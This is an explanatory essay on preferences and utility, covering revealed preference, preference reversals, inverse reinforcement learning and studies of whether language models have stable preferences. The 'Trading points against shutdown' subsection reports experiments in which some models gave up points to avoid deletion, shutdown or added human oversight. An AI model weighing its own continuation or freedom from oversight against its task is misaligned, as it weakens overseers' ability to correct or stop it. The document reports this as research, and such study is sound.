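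Such an agent may end up behaving as if her preferences were complete. Petersen compares her to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off toward the water. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the agent still completes her preferences under the rule, only at the very start. The objection is partly right, since a utility function would fit everything the mule does after its first step. But the function would not help predict that step, and a slightly larger bale of hay might not change which way the mule goes. When an agent meets options it had not foreseen, its preferences may become more complete in practice, but Petersen shows that there is a limit to this.

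### Whether brains use a common currency

The weighted scores in Nora's example require a *common currency*, a single internal scale for the values of all options. Some researchers have argued that a brain must have one for options to compete at all. Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, rejects the strong form of this argument. Majority voting and fixed priority illustrate the problem, since each produces a choice between any two lunches without putting them on a common scale.

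In his 2014 paper, Spurrett distinguishes order in an agent's choices from order in the process behind them. He says an agent has an *ultimate* currency if its behaviour fits a single ranking, whatever causes it. A *proximal* currency is a set of internal states that the agent's brain uses to select actions and that carry information about the values of options. A chess program that scores possible positions and picks the move with the best score has a proximal currency.

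Behaviour can be well ordered without a utility function. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them because it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. This mechanism doesn't represent the value of either eggs or food, though an observer might say that the slug values its offspring more than a meal.

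More detailed patterns of choice are better evidence. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover gave rats a choice between pleasant tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats took into account what they would give up by choosing one reward, and they valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain represents both rewards on a single dimension. This inference is reasonable, because a simple rule of priority would not make the values add up in this way, but it covers only two rewards, not everything a rat does.

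Neuroscientists have also looked for the currency in the brain. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They inferred the relative value of the juices from the monkeys' choices. For example, if a monkey took one drop of one juice as often as two drops of the other, they counted a drop of the first as worth two of the second. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. Others varied with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and so seemed to put both juices on one scale. These signals did not depend on where the offers appeared on the screen or which way the monkey had to move its eyes.

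In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv challenged the usual interpretation of such results, arguing that neurons whose activity varies with value may be responding to something else correlated with value, and that animals may learn directly what to do in each situation without calculating values on a common scale. Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues had reported in 2020 that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex could bias monkeys' choices between juices. That finding makes it harder to dismiss activity there as a by-product of choice, though it doesn't by itself show that the neurons represent value.

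Even on the most favourable interpretation, the juice experiments do not show that habit, appetite and planning share a currency. Both options were drinks, so the neurons may encode the value of everything that appeals to appetite without representing the strength of a habit. Spurrett allows for this possibility in *The Descent of Preferences*, where he imagines a creature that has detailed preferences among foods but switches between foraging and other activities by some other means. Similarly, Nora could have a finely graded scale for lunches and still go to the café only because it is one o'clock. Some of the order in people's choices may also come from outside them. Andy Clark has argued that orderly economic choices depend heavily on the structured settings in which people make them.

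### Which strength a utility number measures

A common currency would need some quantity to represent. The obvious candidate is the strength of a desire, but Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that there is no single such quantity. He distinguishes at least five:

- *Felt intensity*: how strong the feelings are that come with the desire.
- *Valuation*: how highly the person values the thing, whether in explicit judgments or in the way that rewards shape her learning.
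- *Motivation*: how strongly the desire inclines her to act.
- *Persistence*: how long she keeps the desire, and how well it survives setbacks.
- *Recurrence*: how often it comes to mind or makes itself felt.

A desire can be strong in one of these five respects and weak in another. Heathwood's smoker craves cigarettes but doesn't smoke, so the felt intensity of his desire is high and his motivation is low. Smokers report stronger cravings when experimenters lead them to expect a cigarette soon, although it is doubtful that they want it more than before. Someone who longs for a war to end may think about it many times a day without being inclined to do anything, because nothing she could do would help. Burdman argues that none of the five is what desire strength really is, and that one matters more than another only for a particular purpose. He leaves open how closely they correlate in practice.

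A utility number derived from choices comes closest to motivation, but it isn't the same thing. Nora's total of 2.1 for the curry combines her appetite with the effects of habit and planning, so it doesn't measure the strength of any one desire. Her appetite could grow while the total stayed the same if the habit weakened enough.

The utility number may also leave out how often a desire recurs. According to Burdman, addicts can usually resist each urge to take a drug, and much of their difficulty comes from how often the urges return. Suppose a man resists any given urge 99 times out of 100. With two urges a day, he has an 87 per cent chance of getting through a week without the drug. With twenty a day, his chance is only about 24 per cent. Anyone who watched a single choice would say he strongly prefers to abstain, and would assign the same utilities in both cases. To predict whether he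 will get through the week, one also needs to know how often he faces the choice.

The weekly result is also a fact about behaviour, so an economist could include it in a larger model. But that model would need a separate number for how often the urge occurs, and using a bigger difference in utility instead would be misleading.

### Utility that describes and utility that an agent computes

A utility function may describe an agent's choices, or the agent may compute it and use the result to choose. An agent that computes values may still make choices that no single utility function describes. A chess program picks the best-scoring move among those it has had time to examine. With another minute, it may score the same move lower and choose another, so its moves may not fit any single ranking.

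Conversely, one utility function can describe two people even if only one of them computes anything like it. Suppose Nora now gives habit a weight of 0.2, appetite 0.3 and planning 0.5, so the soup scores 2.3, the sandwich 1.9 and the curry 1.8. Her colleague Omar has the same three rankings, but he always follows the planning one. Both choose soup over the sandwich and the sandwich over the curry, so a utility function of 3 for soup, 2 for the sandwich and 1 for the curry describes them equally well.

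The café then hires a better cook. Appetite's score for the curry rises from 3 to 5 for both Nora and Omar, while their scores from habit and planning stay the same. Nora's total for the curry rises to 2.4, so she switches to it, but Omar keeps eating soup. His choices still fit a utility function, but nobody could have predicted from that function alone that he would keep eating soup when Nora switched.

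## Reading preferences off choices

One utility function can describe two people who choose in different ways, as it did Nora and Omar. Economists still fit utility functions to what people buy, mostly to predict purchases in situations nobody has observed. They know exactly when such a function exists, but it is much harder to say what the function shows about the buyer.

### From purchases to a utility function

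When Paul Samuelson began this work in 1938, he wanted to get rid of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure. According to Beck, he hoped to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. His condition applies to two bundles of goods at a time. If a buyer takes bundle A when she could have afforded B, she *reveals a preference* for A over B, and she must then never take B when she could afford A.

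Suppose that a woman buys only honey and jam:

| Day | Honey, per jar | Jam, per jar | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 honey, 4 jam | £10 | £8 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 honey, 2 jam | £10 | £8 |

On each day she could have bought the other day's jars and kept £2. She therefore reveals a preference for Monday's jars over Tuesday's and for Tuesday's over Monday's, which violates Samuelson's condition.

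With three or more goods, someone can pass this test for every pair of bundles and still reveal preferences that form a cycle. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger condition that rules out cycles of any length, and showed that it has the same implications for demand as utility theory.

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to finite lists of purchases, the data economists actually have. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a continuous and increasing utility function fits the data if and only if the data contain no cycle of revealed preferences with a strict step. A step is strict if the buyer could have bought the other bundle for less than she spent.

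Afriat also showed how to construct the function. Each day gets two numbers, a utility *u* for what the buyer took and a positive rate λ at which extra spending that day would have added utility. For any two days *i* and *j*, the numbers must satisfy

u(j) ≤ u(i) + λ(i) × (cost of j's bundle at i's prices − amount spent on day i)

Suppose the woman makes the same purchase on Monday but has only £7 on Tuesday, and buys three jars of honey and one of jam. Those jars would have cost £5 on Monday, while Monday's jars would have cost £8 on Tuesday, more than she had. The conditions are

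- u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 5 × λ(Monday)
- u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) + 1 × λ(Tuesday)

Utilities of 5 for Monday and 0 for Tuesday, with rates of 1 and 5, satisfy both. The utility of any other bundle is either 5 plus the difference between its cost at Monday's prices and 10, or five times the difference between its cost at Tuesday's prices and 7, whichever is smaller. Three jars of each cost £9 on either day, so they score 4, the smaller of 4 and 10. The function therefore ranks this bundle below Monday's, although she has never bought it. Other numbers would also satisfy the conditions and might rank some bundles differently.

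For the purchases in the table, the same method requires u(Tuesday) to be at least 2 × λ(Monday) below u(Monday) and u(Monday) to be at least 2 × λ(Tuesday) below u(Tuesday), and no numbers satisfy both requirements.

### Inconsistent buyers and consistent habits

The woman's tastes may have changed between Monday and Tuesday. She may have misread a label. Two processes may control her shopping, so that she follows a list on Mondays but stops on her way home on Tuesdays and takes whatever looks good. Or she may think a higher price means better jam, in which case an economist who doesn't know this has misdescribed her options, as in the argument from belief.

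Her later purchases would help decide between these readings. If her taste has changed lastingly, they should be consistent with one another. If she misread labels, violations should be scattered and become rarer when she takes more care. If two processes alternate, her choices should remain consistent within each setting and inconsistent between settings. But an economist who sorts purchases by setting has to limit how finely the settings are divided. If every purchase has its own setting, no two purchases can conflict, so no set of purchases could fail the test.

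Economists who suspect error often measure how far the data are from consistency. One measure, the Afriat index, is the largest share of each day's spending that can be counted without producing a violation. Here it is 80 per cent, or £8, because the other day's jars do not cost less than that. On this measure, the violation looks like a waste of up to a fifth of her money, which makes sense if she was careless but not if her tastes changed. Even if the violation was an error, economists may not be able to recover a single utility function from her choices. According to *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024), minimising the standard measures of misfit usually doesn't yield a best-fitting function, although some robust preferences can still be derived from the data.

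Consistent purchases can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a man always spends £6 on honey and £6 on jam. At Monday's prices he gets six jars of honey and three of jam, and at Tuesday's prices three and six. His choices will be consistent at any prices, because dividing a budget equally between two goods always gives the largest possible product of the two quantities. The function "jars of honey times jars of jam" therefore represents his purchases. Yet he may have stopped liking jam years ago and now give it all to his neighbours. His purchases would look the same, and we would need something like the devaluation test for rats to show that he buys jam out of habit.

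Thoma treats preferences as patterns partly because people choose in such different ways. Given those differences, anyone who wants to know what the man values now has reason not to rely on the pattern alone.

### When choosing and pricing disagree

If a person's preferences guide everything she does with two gambles, she should ask a higher price for the one she would choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted that people would often do the opposite. They paired a safe bet with a long shot of about the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, an average of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, an average of $3.94.

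In the first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of these students, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Only 29 ever made the opposite reversal. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose. These ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

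Over all the pairs analysed, their answers divided as follows:

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether one preference plus random error could produce these figures. In their model, a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and reports the opposite of the true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The error rates cancel out of the calculation, which leaves

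p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29

But p(1 − p) can't be more than 0.25, its value when p is one half. Even then, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one was nearly fourteen times as common as the other. This rules out the simplest account of error, though not every account. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), for example, study reversals on the assumption that preferences are themselves probabilistic.

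The students also seem to have used different information in the two tasks. In a second experiment, people chose the safe bet more often when the long shot's possible loss was larger compared with the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.82), but the difference in losses had no effect on the prices they named. The ratio between the two prizes affected those prices but not people's choices.

In a third experiment, 14 carefully trained students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Six reversed every time they could have, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 all three times. His final prices were 400 for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot, and he said he was satisfied with all his answers. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points,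 swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this money pump, and two refused to change anything.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They conceded in the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that, at face value, the data suggest that no optimisation principle lies behind even the simplest choices. Collins and James (2015) recount that the reversals persisted despite all the changes Grether and Plott made to the method, but that James Cox and Grether made them less frequent in 1996.

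Reversals may mean that one method measures a single preference badly, or that the methods measure different things, as a scale and a tape measure do when they rank two friends differently. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation favors the first interpretation. They suggest that people set a price by starting from the prize and subtracting too little for the risk. Someone who does this is miscalculating rather than expressing a second desire. In the first experiment, prices for the safe bets were close to their expected value, while prices for the long shots were $3.56 too high on average. In some later experiments with repetition and feedback, the two kinds of reversal became about equally common, as they should if practice removes the bias and leaves only random error.

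Some students, however, defended both answers. One said that he used "two different models" and wouldn't change them. Another said that his assessment of the long shot changed when he saw it alone, because "it wasn't being compared with something". His remark raises the possibility that he had no ranking of the two bets until someone asked for one, and that each way of asking produced its own ranking. If so, neither answer would be good evidence of a lasting preference, but the conflict between them would not show that he has two kinds of desire. He presumably wanted more points in both tasks, and the conflict could come entirely from how he combined prizes with probabilities, as with the lotteries that produce cycles.

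### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Computer scientists also face the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes what a person does and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The usual methods assume that people act more or less optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption. The program must then infer the reward function *R* together with a *planner*, which is whatever turns *R* into behaviour, including all of the person's biases.

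They assume that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Even so, any reward function at all fits the behaviour if one chooses the planner to match. Suppose an agent always takes tea rather than coffee:

| Planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest value | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Takes whatever has the lowest value | −1 | 0 | tea |
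| Takes tea regardless of value | 0 | 0 | tea |

The agent may love tea and succeed in getting it, hate tea and get everything wrong, or act from habit with no goal. A machine that acts on the wrong description can do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, without further assumptions, whatever the machine does could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists normally deal with such problems by preferring the simplest hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any such program is enough to work out the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. But each row of the table needs only a few instructions beyond that. For example, the reward function can give 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything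 else, and the planner can pick the highest value. All three descriptions are therefore among the simplest. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function in the true description also gives an alternative of almost the same length.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the description most people would accept is more complicated than those in the table, because it has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, the prices people offered for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of someone's planner would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

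Someone who accepts the action theory of desire may not be troubled by the minus sign. That theory counts any state that reliably leads its owner to get tea as a desire for tea, so the "hater of tea" is only the tea lover described in an odd notation, much like Zynda's rewritten probabilities. This reply is less convincing on the pleasure theory, since an agent might get tea every time and dislike it every time. The reply also doesn't rule out the agent with no goal. That agent differs from the tea lover in how its choices come about, but by hypothesis the two behave the same in every situation.

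### Assumptions that restore the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that it can't learn these assumptions from behaviour. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what others want. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

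Samuelson's and Afriat's methods assume that people always take what they prefer. A weaker assumption, *noisy rationality*, allows for occasional slips by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If someone takes tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, or about 1. But if a man who is trying to lose weight buys chocolate on 73 per cent of his visits to a shop because it is next to the till, the method assigns a higher value to his buying chocolate than to his leaving it.

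Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the planner and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the person's goal is known, then use it where the goal is unknown.

All of these methods become harder to defend if several processes control what people do. Noisy rationality assumes that mistakes are random, but a habit produces the same mistake every time its cue appears. A single list of biases assumes a single planner, but a model of someone who acts sometimes from habit and sometimes from a plan needs two planners and a rule for when each is in control. Learning the planner from known goals assumes that people make everyday choices the same way they carry out an assigned task. If researchers tell someone to win as many points as possible, she will probably plan carefully,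 and what they learn about her planning may not apply to what she buys on the way home.

Evidence from inside the agent could help, since different mechanisms could produce the behaviour in the table. Brain recordings might show whether someone evaluates tea before taking it. Such evidence goes beyond behaviour, so it doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. But if it showed that one process assigned value to the chocolate and another to losing weight, researchers would still have to decide which goal to call the man's own.

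### Which choices to count

Economists face this decision when they judge whether a policy would make people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge this without inferring any goals. They distinguish the options from the *ancillary conditions* of a choice, such as its timing, how the options are presented, and which one is the default. These conditions may affect what someone picks, but the economist sets them aside when judging her welfare. Roughly, a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if she never takes y when x is available. Suppose she takes tea over coffee in the morning and coffee over tea in the evening, but never takes cocoa when she can have either. By this criterion, tea and coffee are both better for her than cocoa, but it leaves open which of the two is better.

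The relation can't form a cycle, though it need not be transitive. Bernheim and Rangel describe it as the most discriminating criterion that never overrules choice. It resembles Nora's rule of unanimity, but it requires agreement between choice situations rather than between processes in her head. Bernheim and Rangel contrast it with a proposal by Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman, who explain a person's inconsistent choices as compromises between conflicting preferences she holds at the same time, and judge her welfare by what those preferences agree on. Bernheim and Rangel see no need to suppose that she has such preferences, because they think choices deserve respect in themselves, not as evidence of something else.

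Someone still has to decide which conditions are ancillary and which are part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a condition as part of the option if it would stay the same when someone else made the choice on the chooser's behalf. A car's color would stay the same, but "chosen by me in advance" would change its meaning if a planner did the choosing. They also treat hunger as part of the option. The rule is harder to apply to the smell of baking at a shop door, which may make a bun more enjoyable, as hunger does, or may only make it harder to resist, as a cue can.

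Economists may also discard some choices. If someone plans on Sunday to save money and spends it on Monday, one economist may discard Monday's choice as a lapse of self-control. Another may discard Sunday's, arguing that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices can't show which economist is right, and they prefer to keep both choices and accept the ambiguity. But they admit that if one included every conceivable situation, people might be so inconsistent that their choices would be almost useless as a guide.

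Their approach avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it doesn't require an economist to separate goals from planners. But it gives the wrong result for the man who buys jam out of habit. He always takes six jars of honey and three of jam when he could have had twelve of honey, so the criterion ranks the jam he gives away above the honey he would have eaten. An economist could discard his purchases as habitual, but to justify that she would need evidence of how he makes them, which the purchases alone don't provide.

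## Whether language models have stable preferences

An economist usually has to infer a buyer's utility function from a few purchases, made at whatever prices the buyer faced. Researchers who study language models can repeat a question thousands of times in fresh conversations, and sometimes read the numbers that produce the answer. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. If a prompt offers options A and B and asks for one letter, the letter the model outputs is its "choice". In this section, a preference is a pattern in such choices, whether or not a mental state produces it.

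### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the answers of 23 models. They used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt gave the model two descriptions, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers into a probability. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that picked the most informative pairs.

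The fit assumes that an outcome's utility varies at random around an average, following a bell curve. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If a parrot has an average utility of 2, a kayak has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

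Some sets of answers don't fit any assignment of average utilities and variances. For example, a model might choose the parrot over the kayak 84 per cent of the time and the kayak over a bicycle 84 per cent of the time, but split evenly between the parrot and the bicycle. The even split requires the parrot and the bicycle to have the same average utility, while the other two results require the kayak's average to be below the parrot's and above the bicycle's.

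### Why the choice rule proves little

If a model answers with a single token, its choice has the form of a random-utility model whatever the question is. The model first computes a score, or *logit*, for every token. The standard rule has the same form as noisy rationality, with each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If A has a score of 2, B has a score of 1, and all other tokens score too low to matter, then

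P(A) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

and P(B) is about 0.27. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is the same as a model of choice that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972. In McFadden's model, each option's utility receives a random shock, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, utilities of 2 and 1 also give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A setting called *temperature* divides the scores before the calculation, which has the same effect as changing the size of the shocks. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of A rises to 0.88, and at 2 it falls to 0.62.

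The same rule would apply if the prompt asked which of two cities lies further north, or if the model always answered "A". Each score belongs to a letter in one prompt, not to tea or coffee. If the next prompt lists the drinks in a different order, the model computes new scores, and the rule doesn't guarantee that they will be consistent with the old ones. Buchanan and Foster point out that the scores within a single prompt can't form a cycle, because they are numbers. Only choices from separate prompts can test whether a model's preferences are transitive.

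The scores therefore have to pass further tests before it makes sense to call them utilities. Researchers have studied three properties:

- *Coherence*: the model's choices fit together, so that they don't form cycles and improving an option doesn't make the model less likely to choose it.
- *Stability*: the choices stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order or wording of the options.
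- *Agreement*: different models rank the options in the same way.

If a model ranked tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa in one wording of a question, but reversed the ranking in another, its preferences would be coherent within each wording but not stable across wordings. Two models could also each have coherent, stable preferences and still have opposite preferences on every comparison.

### Cycles and capability

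If a model chose between each pair of three options by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible results would be cycles, so a quarter of its triples would be cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became much rarer as models got larger, with an estimated probability below 1 per cent in the largest models. This is good evidence of coherent preferences among the 500 outcomes.

The larger models also gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. That inference is weaker, because a model told to answer "A" or "B" has to pick a letter even if it has a preferential gap. To detect a gap, researchers would need a test like the one with the Fabergé egg and the extra dollar.

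Hypothetical questions also have no consequences for the model that answers them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had each of 20 models work on the tasks it chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora. In another, it picked one of two work tasks, drawn from 44 occupations, and began to do it. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, but the models could not have known this would happen.

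On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Part of the trend came from *position bias*, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, favoured whichever work task was listed first by odds of about 257 to 1. If researchers shuffle the order, a model that always takes the first option is in effect choosing at random, and it produces cycles as often as random choice would.

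When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions was −0.60 among 14 models. For work tasks it was only −0.25 among 13, which could easily be due to chance. They consider the results for all 20 models more representative, since choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model. But the smaller sample is more informative about whether more capable models have more orderly rankings of work tasks, and it doesn't settle that question.

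### Small improvements to an option

A model's preferences among a fixed set of options may contain no cycles, and the model may still respond strangely when one option changes slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by turning 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues into "ladders" of seven versions that differed in one valuable property. In one ladder, a person spends ten minutes feeling anything from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of their life. One language model wrote the ladders, the researchers reviewed them by hand, and they used another model to remove any with an unclear order.

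They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. A model that values happiness should choose the ladder option over the alligator at least as often when the option offers more happiness. A single drop in that rate anywhere in the ladder's seven steps counts as a failure. The 100 ladders and 30 alternatives gave 3,000 results for each model.

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Only 59.5 per cent of the results passed when the models compared these versions with the fixed alternatives. Scores on this second test ranged from 10.1 per cent for a base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, to 80.1 per cent for a version of Claude Opus 4.6. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show that GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose happiness over the alligator less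 often when "mild, low-key happiness" was changed to ordinary happiness.

Models did better when they could write out their reasoning before answering, as the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

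Mini did better than the largest model in both columns, so coherence on this test doesn't simply increase with size. Ajavi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent language models are.

Their results may seem to conflict with the low rate of cycles more than they do. A ladder has six steps up, so a model that got each step right 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 61 per cent of the tests (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). A model can also fail without a cycle. If it chooses happiness over the alligator 90 per cent of the time at one level and 80 per cent at the next, it fails but still usually prefers happiness at both levels. Only a fall that changes which option the model usually picks would create a cycle. Ajavi and colleagues note that one small dip is enough for a failure, even if the model's choices mostly rise along the ladder.

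The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the dips. But the ladders test coherence and stability together, because the versions of an option also differ in wording. A longer or stranger description of happiness may make a model less likely to choose it, for reasons unrelated to how much happiness it describes.

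### Trading points against shutdown

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave language models options that might matter to an AI in particular. They told each model to choose 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points, and to get as many points as possible. In five scenarios, choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, such as less computing capacity, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, at a level from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 would earn the model free time. They collected 50 answers at each level from each of eight models.

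A model that weighs points against deletion should give up the 3 points once the level is high enough. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, switching between levels 4 and 5. But choices varied significantly with the level in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and Mikaelson and colleagues counted only 5 of those 23 as coherent trade-offs. Of the other 43 combinations, they found that 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none.

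They infer that current systems lack unified preferences, but the absence of a trade-off doesn't establish that. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped choosing 3 as soon as the level of deletion rose above 0, and largely ignored the other drawbacks. A simple utility function can describe this pattern if avoiding deletion is worth more than the extra points and avoiding the other drawbacks is worth less. Since the prompt told the models to maximise points, a model that chose 3 every time may also have simply been following instructions.

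The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o are better evidence of a problem. Its fitted curve puts the probability of choosing 3 below one half even when the prompt stipulated a shutdown level of 0. The mere mention of shutdown seems to have affected its choices.

### Changes that should not matter

Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models choices between financial assets, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer at once with a single token. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 on six tests:

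| Test | What a consistent model does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Replies with one of the letters on offer | 0.76–1.00 |
| Monotonicity | Favours an asset with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one asset gradually improves | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Doesn't choose in cycles | 0.86–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical assets the same probability | 0.00–0.84 |
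| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two assets when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.12–0.92 |

The first test is much weaker than completeness in decision theory, because a model with no settled ranking can still reply with a letter. The last test also differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which concerns lotteries.

The models did well on the tests of coherence and badly on the tests of stability. On the reflexivity test, a score of 0.5 means that the model gives one of two identical assets a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25. On the test that adds a third asset, the same score means that the odds between the original two have tripled or fallen to a third.

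But these two tests also favour models with weak preferences. A model that chose every asset at random would score a perfect 1 on both. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored highest on both, had the smallest differences between its scores for different assets. A low result therefore need not mean that a model's ranking is unstable. Buchanan and Foster say that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

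Position bias can change which option a model favours when its preference is weak, but only how strongly it favours that option when its preference is strong. Suppose a model's score for tea is 0.2 above its score for coffee, and whichever drink comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. If tea is first, it leads by 0.7 and the model chooses it with probability 0.67. If coffee is first, tea trails by 0.3 and the probability drops to 0.43. Averaging tea's leads across the two orders recovers the difference of 0.2, but in each order the model favours the drink that came first. If tea's score had been 2 above coffee's, the model would have favoured tea in both orders.

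The seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read always chose an asset that was better in both return and risk, whatever order the two assets were presented in. When the asset with the higher return also had the higher risk, the order determined 14 per cent of the choices. When the two assets had equal fitted utility, the order determined 42 per cent.

### Strong and weak preferences

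Buchanan and Foster also changed the wording of the prompt. For each wording, they estimated how much a model dislikes risk by fitting the function

u = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. With the original wording, β for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091. When the researchers put the same information in a compact table, it fell to 0.0002. For Gemma 4, a larger model from Google, β barely changed.

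An example makes the difference easier to judge. Suppose the choice is between a safe asset with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and a risky one with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent. Once position effects are averaged out, the fitted values imply these probabilities of choosing the risky asset:

| Wording | Llama 3.1 8B: β | Chooses risky asset | Gemma 4: β | Chooses risky asset |
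|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0091 | 47% | 0.0045 | 84% |
| Compact table | 0.0002 | 52% | 0.0044 | 79% |
| Neutral synonyms | 0.0058 | 50% | 0.0050 | 72% |

Llama's estimated attitude to risk, β, changes enormously, but its choice rate moves only from just under half to just over half. Llama was close to indifferent throughout, and β looked like a definite attitude because it was calculated by dividing one small number by another.

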